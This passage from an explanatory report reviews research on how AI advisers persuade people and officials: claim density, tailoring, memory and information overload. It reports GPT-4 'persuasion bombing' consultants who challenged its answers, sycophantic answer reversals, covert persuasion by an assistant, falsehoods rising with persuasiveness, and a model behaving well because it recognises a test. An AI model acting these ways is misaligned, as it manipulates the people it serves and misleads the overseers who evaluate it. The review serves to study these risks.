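- **Legislators, boards and regulators** may never get a clear answer. A policy can fail for reasons unrelated to the advice behind it, and nobody sees how the rejected option would have turned out.
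- **Evaluators at AI companies** get no warning from a model that behaves well because it has recognised the test, unless it later misbehaves in a way that someone notices.

### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could test working referees on closed cases that an independent panel had already re-decided. For several months, the referees would receive these cases along with their normal work, with AI drafts and the usual time limits. They would know that the agency was running a study, but not which cases were part of it. Their rulings in the test cases would not affect real claimants.

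The researchers would randomly vary both the tool's accuracy in the test cases (say, 98% or 85%) and whether referees learned the panel's answer the next day. Every referee would then receive the same faulty draft in an important case. If confirmed success creates predictive credibility, referees who had both the more accurate tool and feedback should approve the draft most often. If apparent competence is enough to create it, referees without feedback should approve the draft at similar rates whichever tool they had. The researchers would also time each review and record which documents referees opened, to help show whether they had weighed the draft and believed it or had stopped checking.

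Such a study would need about 290 referees in each of its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 30% approval, so several agencies would probably have to take part. Giving each referee more faulty drafts would reduce that number, but it would also spoil the good record whose effect the study is meant to measure.

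## Why conversations packed with claims persuade

An AI adviser can change someone's mind in one conversation of ten or fifteen minutes, even without a good track record. Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims the AI makes, is the best predictor researchers have found of how far opinions move. Most of this evidence comes from political conversations with members of the public, who had no duty to check what they read. There are fewer studies of professionals checking an AI's work, and their evidence is weaker.

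### What made some models more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

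Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and talking with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. An earlier, smaller experiment in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle et al., 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one.

Larger models were more persuasive in conversation, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The two versions differed in post-training, which follows a model's initial training on a mass of text and shapes how it responds.

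Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. In the more successful method, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, selected the one it predicted would change the participant's mind most. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of two open models, and made the smaller one at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no detectable difference. A company could accidentally do something like the first method if it rewarded a drafting tool whenever a referee approved a draft, because a referee can approve a draft that is wrong.

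The researchers also compared eight instructions for the models. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and those told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two techniques from political psychology did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and shared experience. Both may work better when people use them. Tailoring the conversation to the participant added less than half a point.

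### More claims and more false ones

Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Claim density explained 44% of the variability in persuasive effect across all conditions in the levers study, and 75% among models with only their developers' post-training. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten otherwise.

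Claim density explains only part of why these conversations persuade. Selecting the most persuasive reply added 2.3 points but only about 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, those claims would account for roughly 0.35 points, so most of the gain must have come from something else about the selected replies.

Models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Overall, 81% of the 466,769 claims that the researchers checked were accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% when it wasn't. Selecting persuasive replies also lowered accuracy slightly. Imitating successful conversations raised accuracy but didn't make the models more persuasive.

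Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, nearly seven of them (30%) inaccurate. The average condition had 5.6 claims per conversation, about one of them (16%) inaccurate.

The falsehoods may be a side effect of producing so many claims rather than the reason the conversation persuades. Telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

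A model can also mislead people on one side of an argument more than on the other. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on this study and a related one about voters, Vargiu and Nai (2025) noted that chatbots were less accurate when supporting right-wing positions. Nature Asia (2025) quotes their concern that this imbalance appears "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

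### AI against practised persuaders

In the experiments with elite debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues told AI systems to use the fact-based approach that had worked best in the levers study, and compared the systems with several groups of humans. Participants weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The table shows how far each human group moved opinions, compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

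| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament had 1,154 entrants, and about the top tenth went on to face the AI. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Incentives and experience made people more persuasive, but no group came close to the AI.

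Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their past conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more claims per conversation. Their effect rose by only 1 point, which could be due to chance.

The chat platform may have made the human persuaders less effective. They couldn't paste text or type while waiting for a reply, so even a debater with eight hours of research had to write every message on the spot. A lobbyist who could use prepared answers might do better.

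### Slowing the AI down

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. To test whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to an AI that wrote about 55 words per message and waited about 92 seconds before sending each one.

The limits cut the AI's claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12 and reduced its effect by 4.2 points. The estimated difference between the AI and the coached debaters was then zero, although the data are compatible with a lead of up to about 1.7 points for either side. The conversations had almost as many turns as before, so people leaving sooner doesn't explain why the AI lost its lead.

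Participants rated the slower AI's arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale, and their ratings for having learned something fell by the same amount. Ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only six or seven points. This pattern suggests that the limits mainly reduced the information people received, as the claim-density explanation predicts.

Because participants were assigned at random, the experiment shows that length and speed together caused the AI's lead. It doesn't show which of the two mattered, or whether the claims made the messages persuasive, because the shorter messages also came with longer waits and fewer claims. Researchers could separate these factors by testing long messages that arrive slowly and short ones that arrive at once, and by varying the number of claims in messages of the same length.

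The coached debaters' persuasiveness is hard to explain by the number of claims alone. They made about 1.6 more claims than before, an increase of 54%, so they must have made between four and five per conversation. The slowed AI made about 12 and used more turns, but was only as persuasive as the debaters. Either each of their claims was more persuasive, or something else about the debaters persuaded people.

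The debater experiments suggest that facts help humans persuade, since the human groups that made more claims were generally more persuasive. Conversations in which humans said they had relied more on stories, values or listening than on facts were no more persuasive than those led by facts. By contrast, Jillian Fisher, a researcher quoted in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, says it is an open question why facts make chatbots more persuasive but not humans.

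### Why accurate claims predicted less

Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of conversations from the first two studies, some with humans and some with AI. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between the groups, and the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

In an invented example, two advisers each make 20 claims and each move opinions by 10 points. All of the first adviser's claims are true, but only 12 of the second's are, and listeners can't tell which claims are false. Counting all the claims would correctly predict that the advisers are equally persuasive, while counting only the accurate ones would wrongly predict that the first is more persuasive.

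Participants seemed unable to tell when a partner's claims were inaccurate. How strongly they felt that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Inaccurate claims, like accurate ones, were also associated with participants feeling they had learned a lot. An overseer who has the evidence on file may be better at spotting inaccurate claims.

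The gap between 89% and 75% is weak evidence by itself, because it rests on only 13 averages. The groups behind those averages also differed in who was writing, how quickly and at what length. When the researchers included both the number of words and the number of claims in their analysis, claims had the stronger link with persuasion, so length alone probably doesn't explain the result. But the researchers didn't assign the number of claims at random, and even a perfect correlation wouldn't show how the claims affect a listener's thinking.

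### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that each claim gives the listener a little more reason to agree. If every claim moved opinions by the 0.3 points found in the levers study, going from 12 claims to 37 would move them another 7.5 points. The actual difference between the slowed and ordinary AI was 4.2 points. This suggests that later claims add less than earlier ones, though the comparison is rough because the two studies counted claims in different conversations.

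Diminishing returns would also make sense if a listener needed to hear only one claim that mattered to them. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of mattering to the listener. The chance of hearing at least one that does would be 46% with 12 claims and 85% with 37. If this explanation is right, an AI that knew the listener's concerns should need far fewer claims. Tailoring had only a small benefit in the levers study, which is evidence against this explanation unless the models were bad at working out what would matter to each person.

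People may also take a large number of arguments as a sign that a case is strong, without weighing each one. This would explain why false claims worked about as well as true ones. If so, people who know the subject should also be swayed less, and AI's lead over humans was somewhat smaller among better-informed participants. That is only weak support, since well-informed people are harder to persuade for other reasons too.

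The last possibility is that listeners had too little time to think of objections. Thirty-seven claims in a typical 14-minute conversation is one every 23 seconds, including time to reply. The slowed AI gave people a minute and a half between messages to think of a counterargument. But opinions formed without much thought usually fade faster, and in a later follow-up AI's effects had not faded faster than those of human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues treat this as a reason to doubt the explanation, and it is equally a reason to doubt that people were just counting arguments.

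These explanations could all be true, and the data can't separate them. The difference matters to an overseer because a referee persuaded by 37 accurate and relevant facts has good reason to sign, while one impressed by a draft's length has no better reason than before. A referee with 20 minutes to check 37 claims has about 32 seconds for each.

### When a professional challenges the AI

The participants in these experiments only had to give an opinion, whereas a person checking an AI's work often asks the system to defend a particular answer. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who did this while using GPT-4. They had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in GPT-4's replies.

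When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be open, but kept its conclusion. When they challenged it further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its rapport with them. For example, it described its errors as minor or told a consultant "You are correct in your assessment" while still defending its original answer. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that users hadn't asked for much of the data and that it could overwhelm them.

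*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, perhaps because only 72 of them tried to check GPT-4's answers.

The study is valuable because it recorded working professionals trying to check an AI on work close to their own. But it had no comparison group whose AI answered challenges plainly, so it can't show how many recommendations the rhetoric changed. A consultant who accepted GPT-4's answer after five challenges may have found the new data convincing or given up. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, says the human is persuaded "or just simply beaten down enough" to accept.

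The consultants also chose when to push back. They may have pushed back hardest where they and GPT-4 disagreed most, and a long disagreement gives a chatbot more chances to use every tactic. An experiment that randomly assigned the number of challenges could test whether pushing back harder causes the escalation.

Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. The first objection is serious because developers have changed how models respond to criticism several times since then. The second matters less. Even when several answers are defensible, a reviewer who finds an error needs to know whether it affects the conclusion, and an apology followed by the same conclusion doesn't help with that.

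### When models give way instead

Other experiments have found the opposite problem, called sycophancy, in which a model agrees with the user at the expense of the truth. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, had six older models judge whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine. A scripted user then disagreed with each judgment and stated the opposite one. The models reversed between 15% and 34% of their judgments, depending on the model. When the user instead asked only "Are you sure?", they reversed between 4% and 11%.

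Average accuracy fell by 6.3 percentage points when the user disagreed. But Jittham also reports that 19.4% of judgments went from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, which should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, though accuracy fell by either calculation.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven newer models with about 760,000 replayed conversations. They ran each conversation with and without a single line of pushback, keeping everything else identical to isolate that line's effect. In stories that called for a moral judgment, GPT-5 mini reversed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently than when there was no pushback. The increase was only 5 points when the user mildly questioned the answer without offering another. Claude Haiku 4.5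 showed the reverse pattern, with an increase of 13 points after the stated opinion and 22 after the mild question. Claude Opus 5 showed no increase in either case.

A reversal can also correct a mistake. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to a challenge by redoing the calculation, and under most of the challenges about 85% to 94% of these recalculations ended on the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing new work, and when the user confidently disagreed, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. A test that counted only reversals would treat both Sonnet 4.6's corrections and Haiku 4.5's abandoned right answers as failures. Most of the models ran without an extended reasoning step, so models that reason before they answer might behave differently.

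The content of a challenge also matters. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked small open models factual questions and studied 81 wrong answers that one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, had repeated when asked again. Asking up to three more times fixed two of the 81, and starting a new chat fixed none. Stating the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. Saying only "I think that's wrong" unsettled correct answers without fixing wrong ones.

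In most cases, therefore, only someone who already knew the answer could correct these small models. They also adopted plausible wrong answers from the user, so a reviewer could mistake a model's repetition of their own wrong hunch for confirmation. Sonnet 4.6's recalculations show that a stronger model can sometimes find its own error, at least when the problem contains everything needed to solve it, which a referee's file may not.

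The same model can be both stubborn and sycophantic. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then gave them advice that supposedly came from another model. Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13% of trials when it could see its first choice and in 33% when the researchers hid it. Yet the models also gave opposing advice more weight than its stated accuracy justified, and reacted to it more strongly than to supporting advice.

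This may explain why GPT-4 kept its position with the consultants while other models changed theirs. Many of the consultants asked for clarification or justification, and GPT-4's own analysis remained in the conversation, whereas Jittham's scripted user asserted the opposite answer. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies also used different models and tasks. The scripted experiments had no human participants, so they show what changes a model's reply but not whether a reviewer would believe it.

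A model that reverses its answers when challenged can mislead a reviewer who assumes that every reversal corrects an error. Suppose a referee challenges all 100 of a tool's draft rulings, of which 90 are right. The tool reverses six of the ten wrong drafts and nine of the 90 right ones. It is six times as likely to reverse a wrong draft as a right one, but nine of its 15 reversals replace a correct ruling with a wrong one. If the referee accepts them all, 13 rulings will be wrong instead of ten. The referee would do better to challenge only the drafts that look wrong, provided the referee can spot the faulty ones reasonably well.

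## Does tailoring a message to the person make it more persuasive?

Experiments have so far found little sign that knowing what matters to a listener lets an AI persuade them with far fewer claims. People sometimes rate a tailored message as more convincing, but tailored messages have usually shifted opinions no more, or only slightly more, than a good message written for everyone. Most of these experiments gave the AI only basic facts, such as a person's age and political party, whereas an AI that had worked with one official for a year would know much more.

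### Four kinds of personalisation

Researchers use "personalisation" for at least four practices. A sender can choose among finished messages, as a campaign does when it shows one advert to pensioners and another to students. A sender can also write a message to suit a profile, such as that of an extravert or a 60-year-old conservative. An AI can respond to what a person has just said in a conversation, and an AI with memory can draw on earlier conversations with them.

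Each practice needs its own comparison. Researchers should test whether choosing a message for each person is more persuasive than sending everyone the one that works best on average. They should also test whether a message written for a profile is more persuasive than an equally good one that the same AI wrote without the profile. To test memory, they can switch it off for some users and leave everything else the same. Responding to replies is harder to isolate, because a conversation usually contains more words and claims than a leaflet. A fair test would compare the conversation with a written message of the same length that makes as many claims.

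Some studies instead compare a message that fits the person with one written for the opposite type of person, which can overstate the benefit of tailoring. Suppose a neutral draft persuades 30 referees in 100, a draft tailored to the referee persuades 31, and a draft written for the opposite type persuades 20. The tailored draft beats the mismatched one by 11 points but the neutral one by only 1, so an AI that knew nothing about the referee could do almost as well with the neutral draft.

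### Adverts matched to personality

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, report some of the best-known evidence that tailoring works. In seven studies with a total of 1,788 participants, they had early OpenAI models write adverts, health messages and political appeals to suit particular traits or values. For example, the more extraverted participants were, the more they preferred an iPhone advert written for an enthusiastic extravert to one written for someone quiet. Of the 33 effects they tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

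Nearly all of these tests compared messages written for different kinds of people. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that the matching messages may not have been especially persuasive, and that the mismatched ones may just have put people off.

Only the last study included generic adverts. The researchers already knew the personalities of its 297 participants, and had ChatGPT write each of them one advert for a weekend in Rome and one for Nike trainers. People who saw the tailored Rome advert first were willing to pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw a generic one first, on a scale that went up to $2,000. For the trainers, the difference was about $5 and could be due to chance.

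Even the Rome result may not be entirely due to tailoring. In the examples the paper prints, all three tailored adverts are longer than the generic one, and the extra detail might have made the trip sound more attractive to anyone. Participants also only had to say what they would pay, not buy anything.

### GPT-4 as a debating opponent

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested tailored messages in live debates. In the study, 900 people in the United States debated either GPT-4 or another participant for about ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned sides at random. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after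 the debate.

Participants whose opponent was GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with that opponent afterwards than participants whose opponent was a human without it. The percentage increase in the number of people persuaded is smaller than the increase in odds. If 40 people in 100 agree more with their opponent after debating a human, the odds are 40 to 60, or about 0.67. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives about 1.21, which corresponds to about 55 people in 100.

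The paper also says that GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. This is the same result in another form (1.812 ÷ 2.812), and it leaves out ties. Suppose someone pairs 100 debates against GPT-4 with 100 debates against humans, and the two opponents are equally persuasive in 40 of the pairs. GPT-4 would be more persuasive in 64.4% of the other 60 pairs, which is about 39% of all 100.

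Neither figure measures the effect of tailoring alone, because GPT-4 without personal information may also have been more persuasive than humans. Its odds were 21.9% higher than theirs, though that difference could be due to chance. The original paper reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the information than without it, but the researchers withdrew that claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error. The *Author Correction* by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) puts the gain in odds from tailoring at 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%.

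In the example above, GPT-4 would win over about 45 people in 100 without personal information and 55 with it. But the interval for that difference runs from about one person fewer to 20 more, so tailoring may have had a large effect in these debates or none.

If the effect was real, the debate's short messages may help explain it. The researchers had told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left room for very few arguments. Choosing the right argument could matter more in that format than in a long conversation, where an AI can try dozens. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the personal information changed which issues GPT-4 raised, since they found no meaningful difference in its writing style. Researchers could test whether the format matters by varying the length of the messages as well as the personal information.

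### Larger studies with a generic message

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, collected ten facts, including age, religion and party, about each of 8,587 people in the United States. GPT-4 then wrote messages of about 200 words using correct facts about the reader, incorrect facts or none, a comparison that most of the personality studies lacked. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinions, compared with a control group that read no message.

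| Issue | No personal facts | Correct facts | Incorrect facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, the untailored messages, which contained no personal facts, did best, although their lead over correctly tailored ones could be due to chance. Tailoring messages to the wrong person halved the effect, so a study that compared correctly tailored messages only with these could have made tailoring look useful. Digital privacy was the only issue on which correctly tailored messages scored higher than untailored ones. Messages tailored to the wrong person scored just as high on that issue, so a good fit with the reader can't explain the result.

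Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader made no clear difference. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments for a policy may appeal to almost everyone. GPT-4 may also misjudge what a group believes, or it may know the group's average view but write for a stereotype. A 60-year-old Republican teacher, for example, may not think like the average older Republican.

In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues showed models each participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it. They also trained some models on conversations labelled with such information and nine facts about each person. They used the same information to help select the most persuasive replies. Across all three methods, tailoring added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. No method added more than 1 point in any of the studies.

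That gain of 0.43 points is small but probably real, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.64. But participants could also tell the "untailored" models what they thought during the conversation, so the gain measures only what advance information adds when an AI can already respond to the person.

Single messages avoid this problem. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) used them in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, with 1,862 people on immigration and 1,819 on school education. A message tailored to the reader's traits and beliefs moved opinions about as far as a generic one. The researchers also tried motivational interviewing, a counselling technique in which the AI asked people about their own reasons and offered no arguments. This technique relied almost entirely on responding to the person, but it was often the least persuasive approach and had no clear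 effect on opinions about immigration.

These experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more, so they would probably have missed a gain as small as the one in the levers study.

### Choosing a message by results

Tailoring has done better when researchers already knew which messages worked for whom. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) first tested a set of political messages on the public, then ran an experiment with more than 5,000 people, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. One group received messages chosen for their age, gender and party, and another received messages picked at random from the same set. Everyone in a third group received the message that had done best overall in the earlier tests, and a fourth group was the control.

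On immigration, choosing messages for each person was more persuasive than either alternative, but Hackenburg and Margetts note that the advantage depended on the issue. Using several attributes to choose a message worked no better than using one. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works." Microtargeting here means combining many attributes, so his remark doesn't contradict the gain from using one.

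GPT-4 had only a person's profile to predict what would persuade them, whereas Tappin and colleagues could use data on how similar people had responded. An AI drafting tool with a record of one referee's approvals would be more like the second case, because it could use the referee's past decisions instead of their age or party.

### Why the studies disagree

In 2024 Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz published a letter criticising Hackenburg and Margetts's study. They argued that GPT-4 had barely tailored its messages, and that demographic facts reveal less about people than psychological traits do. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accepted that the evidence of tailoring was slight, but said they had never claimed that personalisation couldn't work. They said they had used facts such as party, race and age because these strongly influence political views and real campaigns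 can obtain them.

Teeny and Matz have since set out a framework for research on tailoring. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) says that demographic information may be too broad to help much, while beliefs, values and personality should work better. That is plausible, but the levers study gives some reason for doubt. Using participants' own reasons for an opinion added little persuasion, even though those reasons are more specific than a personality score. The article also says that individualised messages generally outperform generic ones, but neither Hackenburg and Margetts nor Argyle and colleagues found this.

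The measured effect of tailoring also depends on the outcome chosen. Matz and colleagues found stronger effects on ratings of a message than on willingness to pay. In one of their studies, each person saw one version of an advert and one version of a political speech, and matching raised the ratings but had no clear effect on how much people would spend or donate. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also reports an advantage for political adverts tailored to personality, but Hackenburg and Margetts point out that several such studies did not directly measure whether attitudes changed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which changes to a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently affect their decisions to donate.

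Tailoring can also go wrong, and the losses may cancel out the gains. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) describes two studies of donation appeals. Correctly tailored messages raised more than generic ones in only one of the studies, and wrongly tailored messages did worst in both.

If correct tailoring adds 0.43 points, as in the levers study, and incorrect tailoring loses 3.1, as in Hackenburg and Margetts's, an AI that always tailors must read people correctly at least 88% of the time to gain on average. This estimate is rough because the studies used different formats and samples, and the true threshold could be quite different. But if incorrect tailoring loses more points than correct tailoring adds, an AI that is unsure about someone should send a generic message.

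Pooled research hasn't yet settled the question. In *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders. That result doesn't show whether tailored AI messages persuade better than untailored ones. In their preprint, they describe personalisation as understudied and say that most studies of language models use the same message for everyone.

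### Memory of earlier conversations

An AI with long-term memory of a user may be more persuasive because it has more information about them, or because they have come to trust it. *MERIT* (2026) describes an AI agent designed to persuade the same user over several years. It stores past conversations, the user's current trust and receptiveness, the approaches that have worked, and how the user negotiates. An AI can keep the kind of record a good salesperson might, but for every user.

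Direct evidence about chatbot memory comes mostly from studies of how people relate to chatbots, not from tests of persuasion. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, and another's received a profile based on a questionnaire. The control group's chatbot started afresh each day.

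People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and rated it as more competent and useful. Neither memory nor the profile detectably changed this. The researchers then asked participants to list unusual uses for a household object. The AI offered suggestions, some of them impossible. Neither kind of personalisation led people to accept more of the impossible suggestions. People whose chatbot had memory accepted more of the plausible ones than the control group did, by about half a suggestion on average, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and may be due to chance.

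The amount of personal information in participants' messages rose in every group, but it rose faster in the memory group. This result was also exploratory, but if it holds up, an AI with memory would gradually get better material for tailoring its messages.

Personalisation may also have put some people off at first. After the first conversation, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to take the chatbot's advice, though the gap later narrowed. During that conversation, the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalise may have been the cause.

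*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a longer trial, in which 2,028 British adults talked with a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, some of them about politics. The researchers randomly gave some of the chatbots memory. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, memory led people to see the chatbot more as a friend than a tool, but did not make it more likeable or engaging.

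### Twelve weeks with the same assistant

The longest of these studies to measure persuasion did not test memory separately. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a custom-built AI assistant. Participants who already used another AI could bring over a document describing their preferences. After four weeks, the researchers instructed some of the assistants to argue against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

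Eight weeks of covert arguments about basic income moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary). A separate group had one openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved opinions by 0.36. The covert arguments were also rare, and only 60% of the people meant to receive them had any conversation that mentioned basic income. If the whole effect came from those people, their opinions still moved by only about 0.06 standard deviations on average.

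So using an assistant for weeks didn't make its occasional remarks very persuasive. But the researchers didn't compare assistants with and without memory, so they can't say what memory added. Also, no group heard the assistant they had used for twelve weeks argue openly about basic income, because that conversation took place with a separate chatbot inside a survey.

An official's AI adviser would often be in that position, because the official would ask it about the case. The covert assistant had few chances to bring up its subject, but that limit would protect voters much better than it would protect officials.

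### Tailoring to officials

All of these experiments used members of the public, so they provide little evidence about whether tailoring works on officials. An official's profession may make some personal facts less useful for tailoring. A referee's age and party probably do little to help predict whether they will believe a claimant who says she was fired. Their past rulings would help more, and a drafting tool might have access to hundreds of them.

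The Dutch police officers were ready to follow recommendations that matched their intuition, which is concerning. Nobody had tailored those recommendations, but a system that learned what an official expected could produce more drafts that matched. The official might approve these drafts more easily whether or not they were right, and would see fewer surprises that might prompt a closer look.

Noticing that a message is tailored to them may not be enough for officials to resist it. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of political adverts tailored to personality.

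Some tailoring also helps officials reason better. One referee may want a timeline first, while another may want the relevant law first. Giving each the layout they prefer could help both find mistakes. An experiment should therefore count approvals of correct drafts as well as approvals of incorrect ones.

### Testing months of interaction

An experiment with the public could separate the persuasive effect of what an AI knows about people from the effect of how much they trust it. Participants would use an assistant for six months, then half would discuss a policy with that assistant and half with a new one. Within each half, researchers would randomly decide whether the assistant could use the person's conversation history, and would keep reply length and the number of claims the same.

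If the history made both assistants more persuasive, the information itself would matter. If the familiar assistant did better even without the history, trust or habit would be the more likely explanation. If the history increased the effect of the openly persuasive conversation in Velez and colleagues' study by a quarter, or 0.09 standard deviations, an experiment as precise as theirs would need about 500 people with the history and 500 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. It would need more people to tell whether the increase differed between familiar and new assistants.

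Few agencies have that many referees, but a drafting tool can tailor some drafts and not others for the same referee. Researchers could take closed cases and prepare faulty drafts with the same facts and the same error. The tool would use the referee's record in a random half of them. About 60 referees, each seeing ten faulty drafts among many sound ones, would be enough to detect a rise in wrong approvals from 20% to 30%.

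The researchers would run this test in the first month and again in the sixth, when the tool would have a much longer record of each referee. If tailored drafts led to more wrong approvals in the sixth month but not in the first, months of interaction would have changed the result. Detecting a 10-point change in the gap would take about 120 referees, each seeing ten faulty drafts each time.

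## How information overload affects regulators and human reviewers

A tailored message can sway officials only if they read it, and many receive far more than they can read. In 1971 Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist who studied organisations, pointed out that information uses up its recipients' attention, so abundant information makes attention scarce. If an office doubles the material it collects without adding readers, it can give each page only half as much attention.

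Experiments on whether extra information makes decisions worse have had mixed results. In a 1974 series, the consumer psychologist Jacob Jacoby and his co-workers asked shoppers to choose among brands of household products, varying the number of brands and the number of facts about each. Shoppers given a lot of information were less likely to pick the brand that best matched their own stated preferences. Critics replied that picking the best of 16 brands is less likely than picking the best of four even by chance, and that extra facts about each brand had helped. The objection about the number of brands wouldn't apply to a similar test on referees, who can only uphold or overturn a decision however much information they receive. A 2004 review by Martin Eppler and Jeanne Mengis, which covered accounting, marketing and management, described a usual pattern in which decisions improve with more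 information up to a point and then get worse.

### Information capture

A US agency that wants to make a rule usually has to publish a proposal, invite public comments and consider everything it receives. Wagner (2010) argues in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* that these procedures reward people for submitting too much.

Suppose an agency proposes a limit on fumes from paint factories. A company that might challenge the rule in court has good reason to put every argument and technical study on the record first. Nothing limits the length of its submission, and the agency has to read all of it. The agency fears losing in court, so it answers each point in detail and the rule grows longer. A small environmental group then has more to read, and few of its donors will pay for a dispute about how often a factory tests its filters. If the group drops out, nobody is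 left to tell the agency which of the company's points are trivial. Appeal courts avoid some of this by limiting the length of briefs and specifying their margins and font size.

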